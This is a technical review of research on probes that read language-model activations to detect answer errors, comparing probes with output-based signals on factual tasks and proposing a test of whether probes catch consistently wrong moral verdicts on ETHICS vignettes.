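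Probes trained to detect errors on Winobias reached AUROCs of 0.92 and 0.93 on the two instruction-trained models. Methods based on the model's output, such as the answer's probability, scored between 0.40 and 0.63 in the main comparison. But a probe at the end of the question, before any answer, already reached 0.80 to 0.82. Winobias sentences either fit a gender stereotype or go against one, and models presumably make most of their mistakes on the ones that go against it. A probe that recognised those sentences could catch many errors on Winobias but be useless on other tasks.

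### Errors that never vary

Selection can't test consistently wrong items, so the evidence on them comes from error detection. Tan and colleagues count an error as self-consistent when the greedy answer and all 15 samples at a temperature of 0.5 share it. For each model, they built two matched sets, one in which every wrong answer was self-consistent and one in which every wrong answer varied between samples. Both sets had the same number of errors and the same number of correct answers, so the amount of training data can't explain a difference in the results.

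The researchers tested four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on TriviaQA and on SciQ, a set of science questions. The table gives the range of AUROC over the eight combinations of model and dataset.

| Method | Self-consistent errors | Errors that vary |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
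| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Probe trained on the other dataset | 0.69–0.79 | 0.86–0.92 |
| Probe trained on the same dataset | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |
| Same-dataset probe combined with a second model's | 0.81–0.93 | 0.89–0.98 |

The same-dataset probe lost 0.06 to 0.14 on self-consistent errors. The drop was largest for Llama3.1-8b on trivia, from 0.93 to 0.79.

The performance of semantic entropy fell far more. To calculate it, a researcher samples several answers, groups those with the same meaning and measures how evenly the samples are spread over the groups. A high value suggests an error. If the entropy is calculated from the same samples that define a self-consistent error, that error has an entropy of 0. No correct answer can have a lower value, so the method can at best tie the error with correct answers that are also unanimous. AUROC counts a tie as half a success,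 so it can't exceed 0.5 for these errors. Two of the eight results are slightly higher, probably because of differences in the samples or the calculation. The same limit applies to moral verdicts for any method that relies only on agreement between samples.

#### A study in which probes held up

In *Confidently Wrong*, Wang (2026) found no such drop for probes on questions about company accounts. Three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters read an excerpt from a financial filing and calculated a figure such as a growth rate. Wang compared each greedy answer with eight more sampled at temperature 0.7, then tested the probes separately on unanimous answers and on the rest.

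| Model | Probe, unanimous answers | Probe, other answers | Best output signal, unanimous answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.62 |

For two of the three models, the probe was more accurate on unanimous answers. These scores should be compared with a baseline above 0.5, because a probe on a copy of Qwen3-8B with random weights reached 0.63. It could predict some answers from surface features of the text.

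The most likely explanation for the different results is that the studies compared errors with different kinds of correct answers. Wang compared unanimous errors with unanimous correct answers, and other errors with other correct answers. Tan and colleagues matched the number of correct answers but, as far as their description goes, not how consistent those answers were across samples. Most correct answers are probably consistent, so an error that varies between samples differs from them both in being wrong and in the model being uncertain, while a self-consistent error differs only in being wrong. A probe that can detect uncertainty therefore has an advantage on varying errors in Tan and colleagues' design but little advantage in Wang's. In line with this, Wang's probes did better on all answers together (0.76 to 0.79) than within either group.

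Wang's test for unanimity is also less strict than Tan and colleagues', because it uses 8 draws rather than 15. When all 8 draws agree, the model could still give a different answer up to 31% of the time (at 95% confidence), compared with 18% when all 15 agree. Some answers in Wang's unanimous group would have varied under Tan and colleagues' test.

The share of errors that are unanimous also varies widely between models. Based on Wang's counts, it was about 62% for Qwen3-8B, 44% for Gemma-2-9B and 13% for Llama-3.1-8B. Where unanimous errors are rare, a probe's average accuracy gives little indication of how accurate it is on them.

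*From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed, 2026) also included only steady answers, both right and wrong, using five samples at a temperature of 1. Semantic entropy scored 0.58 to 0.71 on two Llama models, better than in Tan and colleagues' test but still weak. Two measures of how a model's activations are spread did about as well, at 0.58 to 0.76. Neither uses correctness labels, so they are not trained probes. The paper's own method, which scored 0.70 to 0.78, adds random noise to the numerical form of the question and measures how much the gradient (the direction in which training would adjust the model's weights) changes. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) similarly found confidently repeated errors harder to detect, both from agreement between runs and from the way an answer developed within a run.

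#### Reading a second model

Tan and colleagues improved detection by giving the question and answer to another model and training a second probe on that model's activations. They combined the two scores as

score = (1 − λ) · s_own + λ · s_second

and chose the weight λ on separate validation data. On self-consistent errors, this raised the AUROC of the same-dataset probe by 0.01 to 0.08. Self-consistent errors rarely coincide between models, which helps explain the gain. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made one, only 9.6% led Llama3.1-70B to make the same error consistently.

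When Qwen2.5-72B checked the answers of Qwen2.5-7b, the best λ was 1, so the smaller model's activations contributed nothing to the final score. The improvement therefore doesn't show that those activations contained more than the smaller model's own probe had found. Using the larger model is closer to asking a better-informed model. But models with only 3 billion parameters also raised the score slightly, from 0.83 to 0.84 or 0.85, so some of the benefit comes from combining two different sources.

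### Correct answers that never appear

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, tested what happens when a researcher adds the missing answer. They asked three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and sampled 1,000 answers to each. For every question, they calculated

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer)

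They calculated K with scores from a probe and with scores from the model's output, such as the probability it assigns to an answer. When the probe's K is higher than the K from every output-based score, they call the difference hidden knowledge.

In one example, the question is which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus whose name resembles that of a BMW engine. The candidates included two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four incorrect ones, which makes eight pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. Ranking the answers by the probability Gemma-2-9B assigned to them ordered three pairs correctly, so K was 0.375. The probe ordered all eight correctly, even though "Volvo Buses" never appeared in the 1,000 samples.

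On average, the probe's K was 40% higher than that of the best output-based score (57% higher for Gemma and 14% higher for Llama). These are relative differences, so a rise from 0.50 to 0.70 would count as 40%.

All 1,000 sampled answers were wrong on 56% of the questions. When the researchers added the correct answer, the probe ranked it above every incorrect one on 9% of all questions, or about a sixth of those where every sample was wrong. Chance can't explain this if a question has dozens of wrong candidates. But with only two candidates, as in a two-way verdict, a probe that scored at random would rank the correct one first half the time.

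Using the probe to choose among 1,000 samples raised accuracy modestly, from 21.2% for the greedy answer to 23.7%. When the correct answer was added to the pool wherever it was missing, the probe's accuracy rose to 32.0%. Without these additions, always choosing a correct sample where one existed would have given 44.3%, so the probe missed many correct answers that the models had produced.

These results are compatible with the drop that Tan and colleagues found. Their probes still detected many self-consistent errors, with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.86, which is lower than on other errors but well above chance. Gekhman and colleagues' probe found some correct answers that the models never gave, but it failed to rank the correct answer first on about five sixths of the questions where every sample was wrong. Both findings would follow if activations distinguish right from wrong for some consistent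 errors but not for most.

#### Popular misconceptions

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, found much stronger results on common misconceptions. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit popular falsehoods. The researchers supplied correct and incorrect answers themselves and read the activation at the last token of each. Across four models, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.94, while methods based on output, including semantic entropy, reached 0.44 to 0.64.

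The probe's advantage over asking the model directly largely disappeared on ordinary questions. On three standard datasets, asking Qwen2-7B whether an answer was true scored 0.93 to 0.95, while a simple classifier on its activations scored 0.91 to 0.97. On TruthfulQA, asking the model scored 0.48 and the classifier scored 0.93. Cho and colleagues attribute the low score to the model confidently asserting misconceptions, so that its output reflects its confidence and not whether the answer is correct.

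Cho and colleagues did not sort the questions by repeated sampling, so a given model may get some of these misconceptions right most of the time. However, *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) found that most errors on TruthfulQA stayed the same when the prompt changed, whereas many errors on a medical benchmark looked like guesses.

The probes also had an advantage over Tan and colleagues' because they were trained on both a right and a wrong answer to every question, so they could learn what separates a misconception from its correction with the topic held constant. They did not simply learn that one kind of answer is longer, since length alone scored only 0.54.

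### Simpler explanations for a probe's success

*Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) trained two probes on a model's activations, one to predict the correct option and one to predict the option the model would choose. The probe for the correct option was right more often than the model. The probe for the model's choice was even more accurate, often above 90%. So activations can contain information about both the correct answer and the wrong answer the model is about to give. But some of this information may also be available without a probe, from the model's output probabilities.

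Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, tested this with yes/no logic questions. They gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, a list of premises and a conclusion and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and the other half contained one change that made them invalid. The model's greedy answer was always "yes", so it was right on every valid conclusion and wrong on every invalid one.

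A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96, even for types of argument that were absent from its training data. But the model's own scores for "yes" and "no" did nearly as well. The model answers "yes" whenever

score(yes) − score(no) > 0

The difference was positive for all 1,200 conclusions but tended to be larger for valid ones, which gave an AUROC of 0.89. Raising the threshold from 0 to a value fitted on other types of argument increased the model's accuracy from 50% to 81%. The output probabilities had usually contained the right verdict, but a strong preference for "yes" hid it. The probe's lead over these scores shrank from 0.076 in the smallest model to 0.008 in one with 8 billion parameters.

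The remaining lead is still useful. A version with 4 billion parameters answered 82 of the 1,200 questions wrongly, and the probe gave the right verdict on 52 of them (63%). Across all questions, the probe was right on 95.0% and the model on 93.2%, so the probe must also have been wrong on about 30 questions that the model got right. When the two disagree, the probe is therefore right more often than wrong, but not by a wide margin.

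In another test, models wrote the conclusions themselves, and ten features of the visible text, such as its length and format, predicted correctness at least as well as the probes. These models often failed by writing fragments, which are easy to recognise. One-word verdicts contain few such clues, but the probes still need to be compared with the output scores.

Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, likewise found that activations added little once they had combined the information available from the output into a single strong detector. AUROC rose by about 0.004 on open-ended questions and 0.039 on multiple choice. These averages cover all answers, and the benefit may be larger for steady errors. In Wang's study, the probes led a combination of output signals by 0.02 to 0.08 on all the FinQA answers, but by 0.11 to 0.16 on the unanimous ones. (FinQA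 is the larger of Wang's two sets of financial questions.)

A probe may also detect that a question is hard for any model. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, trained probes on the question alone, before the model answered. Probes on another model's activations often predicted a model's success about as well as probes on its own. The models succeeded or failed together on about 80% of factual questions, so a probe that predicts one model's success will often predict another's. On questions where one model succeeded and the other failed, probes on a model's own activations had a small but consistent advantage for factual questions and none for mathematics. Results for a model with 32 billion parameters were similar.

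### Larger models and other tasks

Self-consistent errors don't seem to disappear as models improve. Tan and colleagues compared Qwen models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on SciQ. The larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more, so these made up a growing share of the total. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026), whose tests included GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, found that 60% of errors (1,213 of 2,014) were highly consistent.

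No published study appears to have repeated Orgad and colleagues' selection test, sorted by error type, on a much larger model. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) comes closest, with a probe that detects wrong step-by-step solutions. The probe's AUROC was 0.67 for a model with 7 billion parameters, 0.76 at 14 billion and 0.98 at 72 billion.

The same study sampled five solutions to each of 50 problems and compared right and wrong solutions to the same problem. The wrong ones received error scores 0.55 to 0.83 standard deviations higher, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.65 to 0.72 if the scores roughly follow a bell curve. Across different problems, five of the nine models scored above 0.9, so much of a high error-detection score can evidently come from separating easy problems from hard ones.

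Probes also transfer poorly between tasks. Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each of ten datasets and tested them on the other nine. Most scored above chance, but they rarely did better than the model's output probabilities, which require no training. The exceptions were mostly pairs of tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions, or Winobias and another test of common sense.

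Later studies also found that probes do worse on datasets they weren't trained on. In Wang's experiments, moving a probe between two sets of financial questions lowered its score by 0.07 to 0.16. In Cho and colleagues' experiments, probes trained only on TruthfulQA averaged 0.39 to 0.66 on three other datasets. On a fourth, they scored 0.18 to 0.47, below chance, although probes trained on that dataset reached 0.99. The activations for the fourth dataset separated right from wrong answers, but along a direction almost unrelated to the one for TruthfulQA. Training on several datasets together raised the average on the first three to between 0.73 and 0.91 for models with at least a billion parameters.

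A probe trained on one set of factual questions can fail on another, so there is little reason to expect it to work on moral verdicts. A probe for moral verdicts needs moral examples in its training data, and its accuracy on each pattern of verdicts has to be measured on moral questions.

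## What probes show about unanimous and split moral verdicts

No published study appears to report how accurate a moral probe is on each pattern of verdicts. The closest evidence comes from Xu and colleagues, who compared the output of two moral probes with how much a model's answers varied between samples. Other researchers have trained probes on moral text, but they report accuracy across all items without sorting the model's own verdicts, so a probe could score well overall and still fail on every item that the model always gets wrong.

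### When two moral probes disagree

Xu and colleagues trained one probe on the deontology section of ETHICS, which is about duties and excuses, and another on the utilitarianism section, where the task is to say which of two situations is more pleasant. They wanted to know whether a model answers less consistently when the two probes confidently disagree. For each scenario, they calculated a conflict score:

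C = |p_d − p_u| × min(c_d, c_u)

Here p_d and p_u are the probabilities that the deontology and utilitarianism probes give for a positive label, and c_d and c_u are the probes' confidences. A probe's confidence is 2|p − 0.5|, which is 0 when p is 0.5 and 1 when p is 0 or 1.

Suppose the deontology probe gives 0.9 and the utilitarianism probe gives 0.2. The probabilities differ by 0.7, the confidences are 0.8 and 0.6, and the score is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. If the utilitarianism probe had given 0.45, its confidence would have been 0.1 and the score about 0.05. A high score requires high confidence from both probes.

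The researchers took scenarios from the quarters with the highest and lowest conflict and sampled 10 answers to each scenario at a temperature of 1.2. They measured how evenly the answers split between the two options using choice entropy, which is 0 when all 10 answers agree, 0.47 for a 9–1 split, 0.88 for 7–3 and 1 for 5–5.

| Model | Scenarios analysed | Correlation of conflict with entropy | 95% interval |
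|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 62 | 0.362 | 0.12 to 0.56 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 200 | 0.290 | 0.16 to 0.41 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 62 | 0.317 | 0.07 to 0.53 |

In all three models, answers varied more when the probes conflicted. The relationship is modest, since even a correlation of 0.362 accounts for only 13% of the variation in entropy. It would probably be weaker across all scenarios, because leaving out the middle half tends to inflate a correlation. For Mistral and Llama, 138 of the 200 sampled scenarios were also dropped because they lacked a valid choice. According to the paper, fewer than 5% of replies lacked one, so such a large loss is hard to explain.

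After submitting the paper, Xu and colleagues ran further checks that weakened the result. When they reworded scenarios without changing the meaning, the probes' predictions for the original and reworded versions correlated only weakly. They also tried steering the model by adding a probe's direction to its activations while it answered. Steering changed how often the model chose option A over option B, but did not make its answers more accurate.

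The steering result may simply reflect how the utilitarianism probe was trained. Each utilitarianism prompt presents two situations as A and B in random order, and the label records whether A or B is more pleasant. A probe trained on this label has to learn something about position. It is unclear how to interpret such a probe's output for a scenario that describes a single action, or its disagreement with the deontology probe.

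Xu and colleagues also did not control for difficulty. An ambiguous scenario could make the probes disagree and the answers vary without either causing the other. If difficulty correlated at 0.6 with both conflict and entropy, that alone would produce a correlation of 0.36 between them (0.6 × 0.6), which is about what Mistral showed.

This kind of control can remove most of an effect. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested whether activations early in a model's reasoning predict a correct answer. Across questions, the activations added little to a baseline that included question difficulty, though they still separated right from wrong answers to the same question. Each scenario has a single entropy value, shared by all its answers, so the conflict score has to be tested across scenarios, where difficulty matters most.

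Even with that control, the correlation would concern only whether verdicts split, because entropy is 0 for both always right and consistently wrong scenarios. A perfect conflict score could identify the flipping scenarios before the model answered, but not which steady verdicts contradict the annotators. With only ten draws, an entropy of 0 is also compatible, at 95% confidence, with a minority verdict that occurs up to 26% of the time.

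Xu and colleagues had labels, probes and repeated answers for the same models, so they could have reported probe accuracy by type. But with 62 scenarios, most types would have included too few to conclude much.

### What other moral probes predict

Many probes that researchers call moral do not predict a verdict. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained probes to distinguish moral sentences from neutral ones matched for length, structure and topic. Some of the moral sentences described dilemmas, such as a nurse giving a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours more agony. The probe is correct if it classifies that sentence as moral, whether or not the nurse acted well.

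Other probes predict the kind of moral reasoning. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, had models reason in four steps and used another model to divide 100 points among five ethical theories at each step. Their probes predicted this division from the activations. They give an example of two models that reach the same verdict through different theories. Both conclude that a doctor may break confidentiality to prevent harm, but one weighs consequences throughout, while the other moves from duty to character to costs and benefits. *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026) likewise tried to recover how people categorise a text on ten moral dimensions, such as care and harm.

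Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, looked for a difference between harmful and safe statements, such as "Women are too emotional to lead" and "Women are effective leaders in many fields." Their method needs no labels. It adds "Yes" and then "No" to each statement and searches for a direction in the activations that makes this quantity small:

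(p_yes + p_no − 1)² + min(p_yes, p_no)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is small when at least one of them is close to 0. The result is closer to a verdict than the other targets, but it concerns a claim about a group of people rather than what someone did.

In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) trained probes on verdicts. They used 4,000 pairs of similar actions, one acceptable and one unacceptable, and kept 200 pairs for testing. In one pair, the narrator tells a supervisor they are too sick to work, either truthfully or as a lie to avoid a shift.

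| Study | What the probe predicts | Result | A verdict on an act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reblitz-Richardson | Whether a text is moral or neutral | 94.2% accuracy on dilemmas | No |
| Huang and colleagues | The mix of ethical theories in a reasoning step | Leading theory correct 63% to 67% of the time at the last step | No |
| *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* | People's ratings on ten moral dimensions | At most 26% of the variation explained | No |
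| Sadiekh and colleagues | Whether a statement is harmful or safe | Better separation in larger models | No |
| Xu and colleagues | Annotators' labels in five sections of ETHICS | 84% to 95% accuracy in Llama-3.3-70B | In some sections |
| Kozlowski and colleagues | Whether an action is acceptable | About 99% accuracy on clear cases | Yes |

The 94.2% accuracy is less certain than it looks. Reblitz-Richardson trained 15 dilemma probes, each on a different conflict between two moral concerns, with 20 dilemmas per conflict. If these probes used the same 80/20 training and testing split as the rest of the study, each was tested on only four new dilemmas and four neutral sentences.

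The range for Xu and colleagues also needs careful interpretation, because both ends come from sections whose labels are not verdicts on an act. One section labels whether a character trait fits a behaviour, and the other labels which of two situations is more pleasant. The labels in the commonsense section are verdicts.

The 99% that Kozlowski and colleagues report is the strongest result for verdicts, but it could still hide complete failure on one type. It corresponds to about four mistakes in 400 test actions. If the model itself were consistently wrong on just those four, the probe would be right on none of its consistent errors. In general, if a probe has an overall accuracy of A and a type makes up a share s of the items, its accuracy on that type is at least

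(A − (1 − s)) / s

If the model were consistently wrong on 10% of the actions, the formula would give (0.99 − 0.90) / 0.10, so the probe would have to be right on at least 90% of those actions. Sampling the model's verdicts on the same 400 actions would therefore be an easy way to get a partial answer, though it may not be very informative if the model makes almost no mistakes on such clear cases.

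The same probes gave much less stable results on contested subjects such as abortion and gun ownership. Kozlowski and colleagues instructed Llama 3.1 8B to respond as a liberal Democrat or a conservative Republican, and applied their probes to actions they expected conservatives to endorse. Depending on the kind of probe, the median probability of "acceptable" was between 3% and 21% under the liberal instruction and between 67% and 97% under the conservative one. Accuracy on the clear cases stayed high under both instructions.

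A verdict probe can thus reflect the viewpoint that a prompt sets up, at least where people disagree. Researchers comparing a probe with a model's verdicts should use the same prompt, including any system message, to sample the verdicts and record the activations.

It is also uncertain whether such probes detect anything specifically moral. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) studied attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens. They wrote pairs of short phrases that differed in a moral standard or another kind of standard, such as prudence or etiquette. They then copied a head's output from one phrase to the other to see how much the model's answer changed. In all 14 models, the heads that changed moral answers had much the same role in judgments of what was rude or unwise.

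These heads also matter for ordinary moral verdicts. When Liga and colleagues removed ten of them in each model, the difference between acceptable and unacceptable ETHICS scenarios shrank by 37% to 39%, compared with 1% to 3% when they removed ten random heads. A probe for verdicts may therefore pick up a general sense that an act is bad. Such a probe would probably do worst on acts that are foolish or rude but not wrong, and the model may well misjudge the same acts.

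### A test that would answer the question

A direct test would begin with a researcher drawing 30 verdicts on each vignette from a model whose activations are available, using the same exact prompt each time, and sorting the vignette into one of the five types. The researcher has to fix the reference labels before anyone sees how the probe performs, or they could choose labels that favour the probe.

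New annotators should then check the consistently wrong vignettes, because mistaken labels could reverse the result. Suppose 40% of these vignettes have the wrong label and the probe is right on 70% of the others. The model was right on the mislabelled ones, so if the probe agrees with the model on 95% of those, it matches the label on only 5%. Its measured accuracy would be 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 5% = 44%, so it would appear to do worse than chance.

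The probe should predict the reference verdict from the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything. This gives one prediction per vignette and works for all five types. On vignettes with divided verdicts, the researcher can also test whether a second probe, at the answer token, gives higher scores to replies that match the reference.

The training vignettes must be separate from the test vignettes and balanced by type. If the model is always right about 95% of the training vignettes, its verdict matches the reference on those, so a probe can reach 95% accuracy by learning to predict the verdict. That probe would then fail on every consistently wrong vignette. If the model is right on half of the training vignettes and wrong on the other half, its verdict doesn't predict the reference, and the probe has to learn something else. Tan and colleagues' matched sets of factual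 errors are a useful precedent. But balanced training could make the probe less accurate on ordinary vignettes, so the researcher should also train one on the natural mix and report both results.

The two verdicts need to be balanced within each type as well. If a model is too strict, most of its consistent errors will be acceptable acts that it calls wrong. If such acts make up 80% of the consistently wrong vignettes, a classifier that always answers "acceptable" will be 80% accurate on that type. ETHICS samples can be very uneven. Huang and colleagues found that 88.3% of their virtue items had the same label, as did all of their utilitarianism items.

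#### Baselines

The greedy answer is a natural baseline because it shows whether the probe improves on the model's usual answer. A majority vote is a useful baseline mainly for flipping vignettes. By definition, it scores 0% on mostly and consistently wrong vignettes, so even a probe that guessed at random would beat it by 50 points. For these vignettes, the relevant comparison is with a coin toss. Accuracy well below 50% would suggest that the probe follows the model's own verdict.

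The probe should also beat methods that use only the words of the vignette. In the pair about the supervisor, the word "lied" is enough to identify the answer. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) requires one of its moral probes to beat a classifier based on word frequencies by at least 10 percentage points.

Another check is to train a probe at layer 0, where the model has not yet combined the words. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) did this with ETHICS commonsense scenarios in *Can LLMs Introspect?* Earlier researchers had derived labels from a model's deeper activations and took the model's ability to predict those labels from examples as a sign of introspection. Singh and colleagues showed that layer-0 probes predicted the labels at least as well as the model did. If a layer-0 probe does as well as a deeper one on consistently wrong vignettes, the deeper activations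 add nothing to the prediction.

Probes can also be compared with a threshold on the model's scores for the words "wrong" and "acceptable", fitted on other vignettes. Villuri and colleagues found that such a threshold corrected many of a small model's answers on logic questions. Putting four worked examples in the prompt did about as well, raising accuracy from 50% to 82%. The moral test should include both methods, because no probe is needed for a consistent error that disappears after a few examples.

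The test must also give near-chance results when there is no signal to detect. Villuri and colleagues checked this with a task that described an ant's moves and stated a final position, which the model had to judge correct or incorrect. On paths too long for the model to follow, the AUROC was 0.58 for the probe and 0.54 for the output scores. On short paths, which the model could partly follow, it was 0.70 and 0.59. A moral version could include vignettes with an essential fact removed, where no method should do much better than chance.

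### How many vignettes the test needs

If a probe has an accuracy of a on n vignettes, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(a(1 − a) / n)

If a probe is 70% accurate on 15 vignettes, the margin of error is 23 percentage points. Fifteen is roughly the number of consistently wrong verdicts in the earlier illustration of a steady model that matches the ETHICS label on 90% of draws. The probe's true accuracy could be anywhere from 47% to 93%, so the result would not rule out guessing at 50%. Reducing the margin to 5 points takes about 320 vignettes of each type.

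Some questions need fewer vignettes. A study would need about 47 to have an 80% chance of showing that a probe with 70% accuracy beats a coin toss. It would need about 73 of each kind to detect a difference between 85% accuracy on flipping vignettes and 65% on mostly wrong ones. Orgad and colleagues found a similar difference on Winobias, but we can only guess whether moral verdicts show one until someone runs the test.

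Existing samples fall well short of even these numbers. In Huang and Zhang's study, only 17 to 65 of the 240 vignettes were non-unanimous for each model, and these are divided among the mostly wrong, flipping and mostly right types. Even if all 65 belonged to one type, the margin of error at 70% accuracy would be 11 points.

Flipping vignettes are the hardest to find. Claude Sonnet 5's answers split almost evenly on ten vignettes, or one in 24, and this near-even category is broader than flipping. At that rate, finding 320 near-even vignettes would mean starting with 7,680 and, at 30 draws each, collecting about 230,000 answers. The commonsense section of ETHICS has only about 10,000 short vignettes, so about 2,300 would be left for training, and fewer than 100 of those would be near-even.

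The researcher can avoid many of these calls by first drawing five answers per vignette and keeping only the vignettes where at least one answer contradicts the reference. This keeps every consistently wrong vignette and 97% of those where the model is equally likely to give either verdict. If 15% of the 7,680 vignettes pass, the screening and 30 new draws for each passing vignette take about 73,000 answers in total, less than a third of the original number. The screen would drop many vignettes that the model gets mostly right, so the researcher would need a smaller random sample to represent those.

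Huang and Zhang's counts come from closed models, whose activations outside researchers cannot read. Open models may give split verdicts more often, as Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek V3 did on van Nuenen and Sachdeva's forum posts. A researcher could also train a separate probe for each of several open models and pool the results. Different models tend to give split verdicts on different vignettes, so pooling should add new cases.

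More contested questions would produce more split verdicts, but their reference answers are less reliable or, as with MoralChoice's high-ambiguity scenarios, don't exist, so there is nothing to score a probe against.

### Whether a second model would help

Tan and colleagues used a second model's activations to help detect consistent factual errors. This worked partly because different models rarely made the same errors (the overlap was 9.6% in their example). Models have less room to differ when a moral verdict has only two options, because two models that are both wrong must give the same answer.

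Models also agree closely on ETHICS vignettes. Huang and Zhang found a typical correlation of 0.92 between two models' shares of "wrong" verdicts. If verdicts are steady and about half of them are "wrong", two models with that correlation would agree on about 96% of vignettes. They would differ on about 10 of 240, and on each of those exactly one model would contradict the label.

Suppose each model contradicts the label on 24 vignettes. Of these 48 errors, 10 are made by only one model and the other 38 form 19 pairs, so the models share 19 of their 24 errors, or 79%. If each contradicts the label on only 12 vignettes, they share 7, or 58%. Both figures are far above 9.6%, so the second model would probably repeat the mistake on most consistently wrong vignettes.

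A second model's activations could still contain information that its verdict does not show. But different models seem to represent evaluative ideas in similar ways. Kozlowski and colleagues compared eight models from four families under liberal and conservative instructions, measuring how the relations between concepts such as "good", "strong" and "liberal" changed between the two. These changes had an average correlation of 0.84 between pairs of models. This evidence is indirect because it concerns political viewpoints and not errors, but it suggests that a second model is less independent than it might appear.

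A second model looks more useful for verdicts that flip. The vignettes on which one model flips overlap only weakly with those on which another does, so the second model will often have a firm verdict where the first flips. On ETHICS, where annotators largely agree, this verdict is probably right most of the time. The researcher could then just ask the second model, and a probe on its activations would be worth training only if it were more accurate than the model's stated verdict.

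Models often agree even on everyday dilemmas, which have less consensus behind them. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), pairs of models that were supposed to debate a dilemma mostly gave the same verdict in the first round. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that models agreed less on dilemmas that prompted them to check their own reasoning more, for instance by writing "but wait". Models agreed on 81.7% of dilemmas that prompted little checking and 24.6% of those that prompted a lot.

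People may well disagree about the same dilemmas. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 13 models on texts that human annotators had labelled for various studies, and found that the models disagreed much more on texts that had divided the annotators. If moral verdicts follow this pattern, a second model will disagree with the first most often where the reference verdicts are least reliable. A test of cross-model probes should therefore report results separately for vignettes where nearly all annotators agree. The models will disagree on fewer of these vignettes, but a correction is more likely to be real.

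## Whether a probe that contradicts a steady verdict shows hidden moral knowledge

Suppose a researcher runs the test described in the previous section and finds a probe that does well on consistently wrong vignettes. The model calls a break-in acceptable in all 30 samples, while the probe gives "wrong" a probability of 0.9. It is tempting to conclude that the model knows the break-in is wrong and doesn't say so. The argument for that conclusion is:

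1. The model gives the same verdict in every sample.
2. A probe on its activations predicts the opposite verdict, which is the reference verdict.
3. The probe reads something that the model itself represents as the right verdict.
4. So the model holds a moral judgment that it does not state.

Even if this works, it establishes a judgment rather than knowledge, because the reference verdict could be mistaken.

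The best support for hidden moral knowledge comes from factual questions. Gekhman and colleagues found that a probe sometimes ranked the correct answer first even though the model never gave it in 1,000 samples. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports similarly that when a model gave the wrong value, a probe recovered the right one 74% of the time, compared with about 2% for guessing. If activations can hold a fact that the model doesn't state, they could presumably hold an unstated moral verdict too.

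There is also a plausible way for a model to keep moral knowledge that its answers don't show. After a model has learned from large amounts of text, developers train it further to respond in the ways they want. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (Wu and Shi, 2026) cites earlier reports that this later training can leave a model's internal structure in place while reducing its influence on the output.

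### Why a verdict can be steady

A steady verdict may reflect a bias toward one word rather than a judgment about the act. Some models answer "no" both when asked whether they approve of an act and when asked whether they oppose it. When a probe contradicts such a "no", the disagreement may come only from that bias, so the researcher should change the question format before looking for a hidden judgment.

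Training can also make answers steadier. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) compared Qwen3-14B before and after post-training on 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of popular misconceptions. It sampled ten answers per question and grouped them by overlap in wording. All ten answers fell into one group on 2 questions before post-training and on 57 after. Some of the earlier variety was probably the same answer in different words, but a change this large suggests that post-training also removed answers that differed in meaning.

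To help test whether training suppressed the reference verdict, a researcher could sample the earlier version of the model, where it is available, on each vignette that the finished model consistently gets wrong. If the earlier version often gives the reference verdict, the probe may be detecting something that training kept out of the answers. If it never does, suppression by training is a less likely explanation.

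### Whether the probe is right on these vignettes

With only two possible verdicts, random guesses would match the reference on about half of the consistently wrong vignettes, so a single contradiction is weak evidence of hidden moral knowledge. The probe has to match the reference on clearly more than half of them.

High average accuracy doesn't guarantee that a probe is right when it contradicts the model. In the earlier illustration, a steady model gives 223 unanimous verdicts, of which 15 are wrong. Suppose a probe matches the reference on 95% of the 208 right verdicts and 60% of the 15 wrong ones. It is about 93% accurate overall, but the model is right in 10 of the 19 cases where the probe contradicts it.

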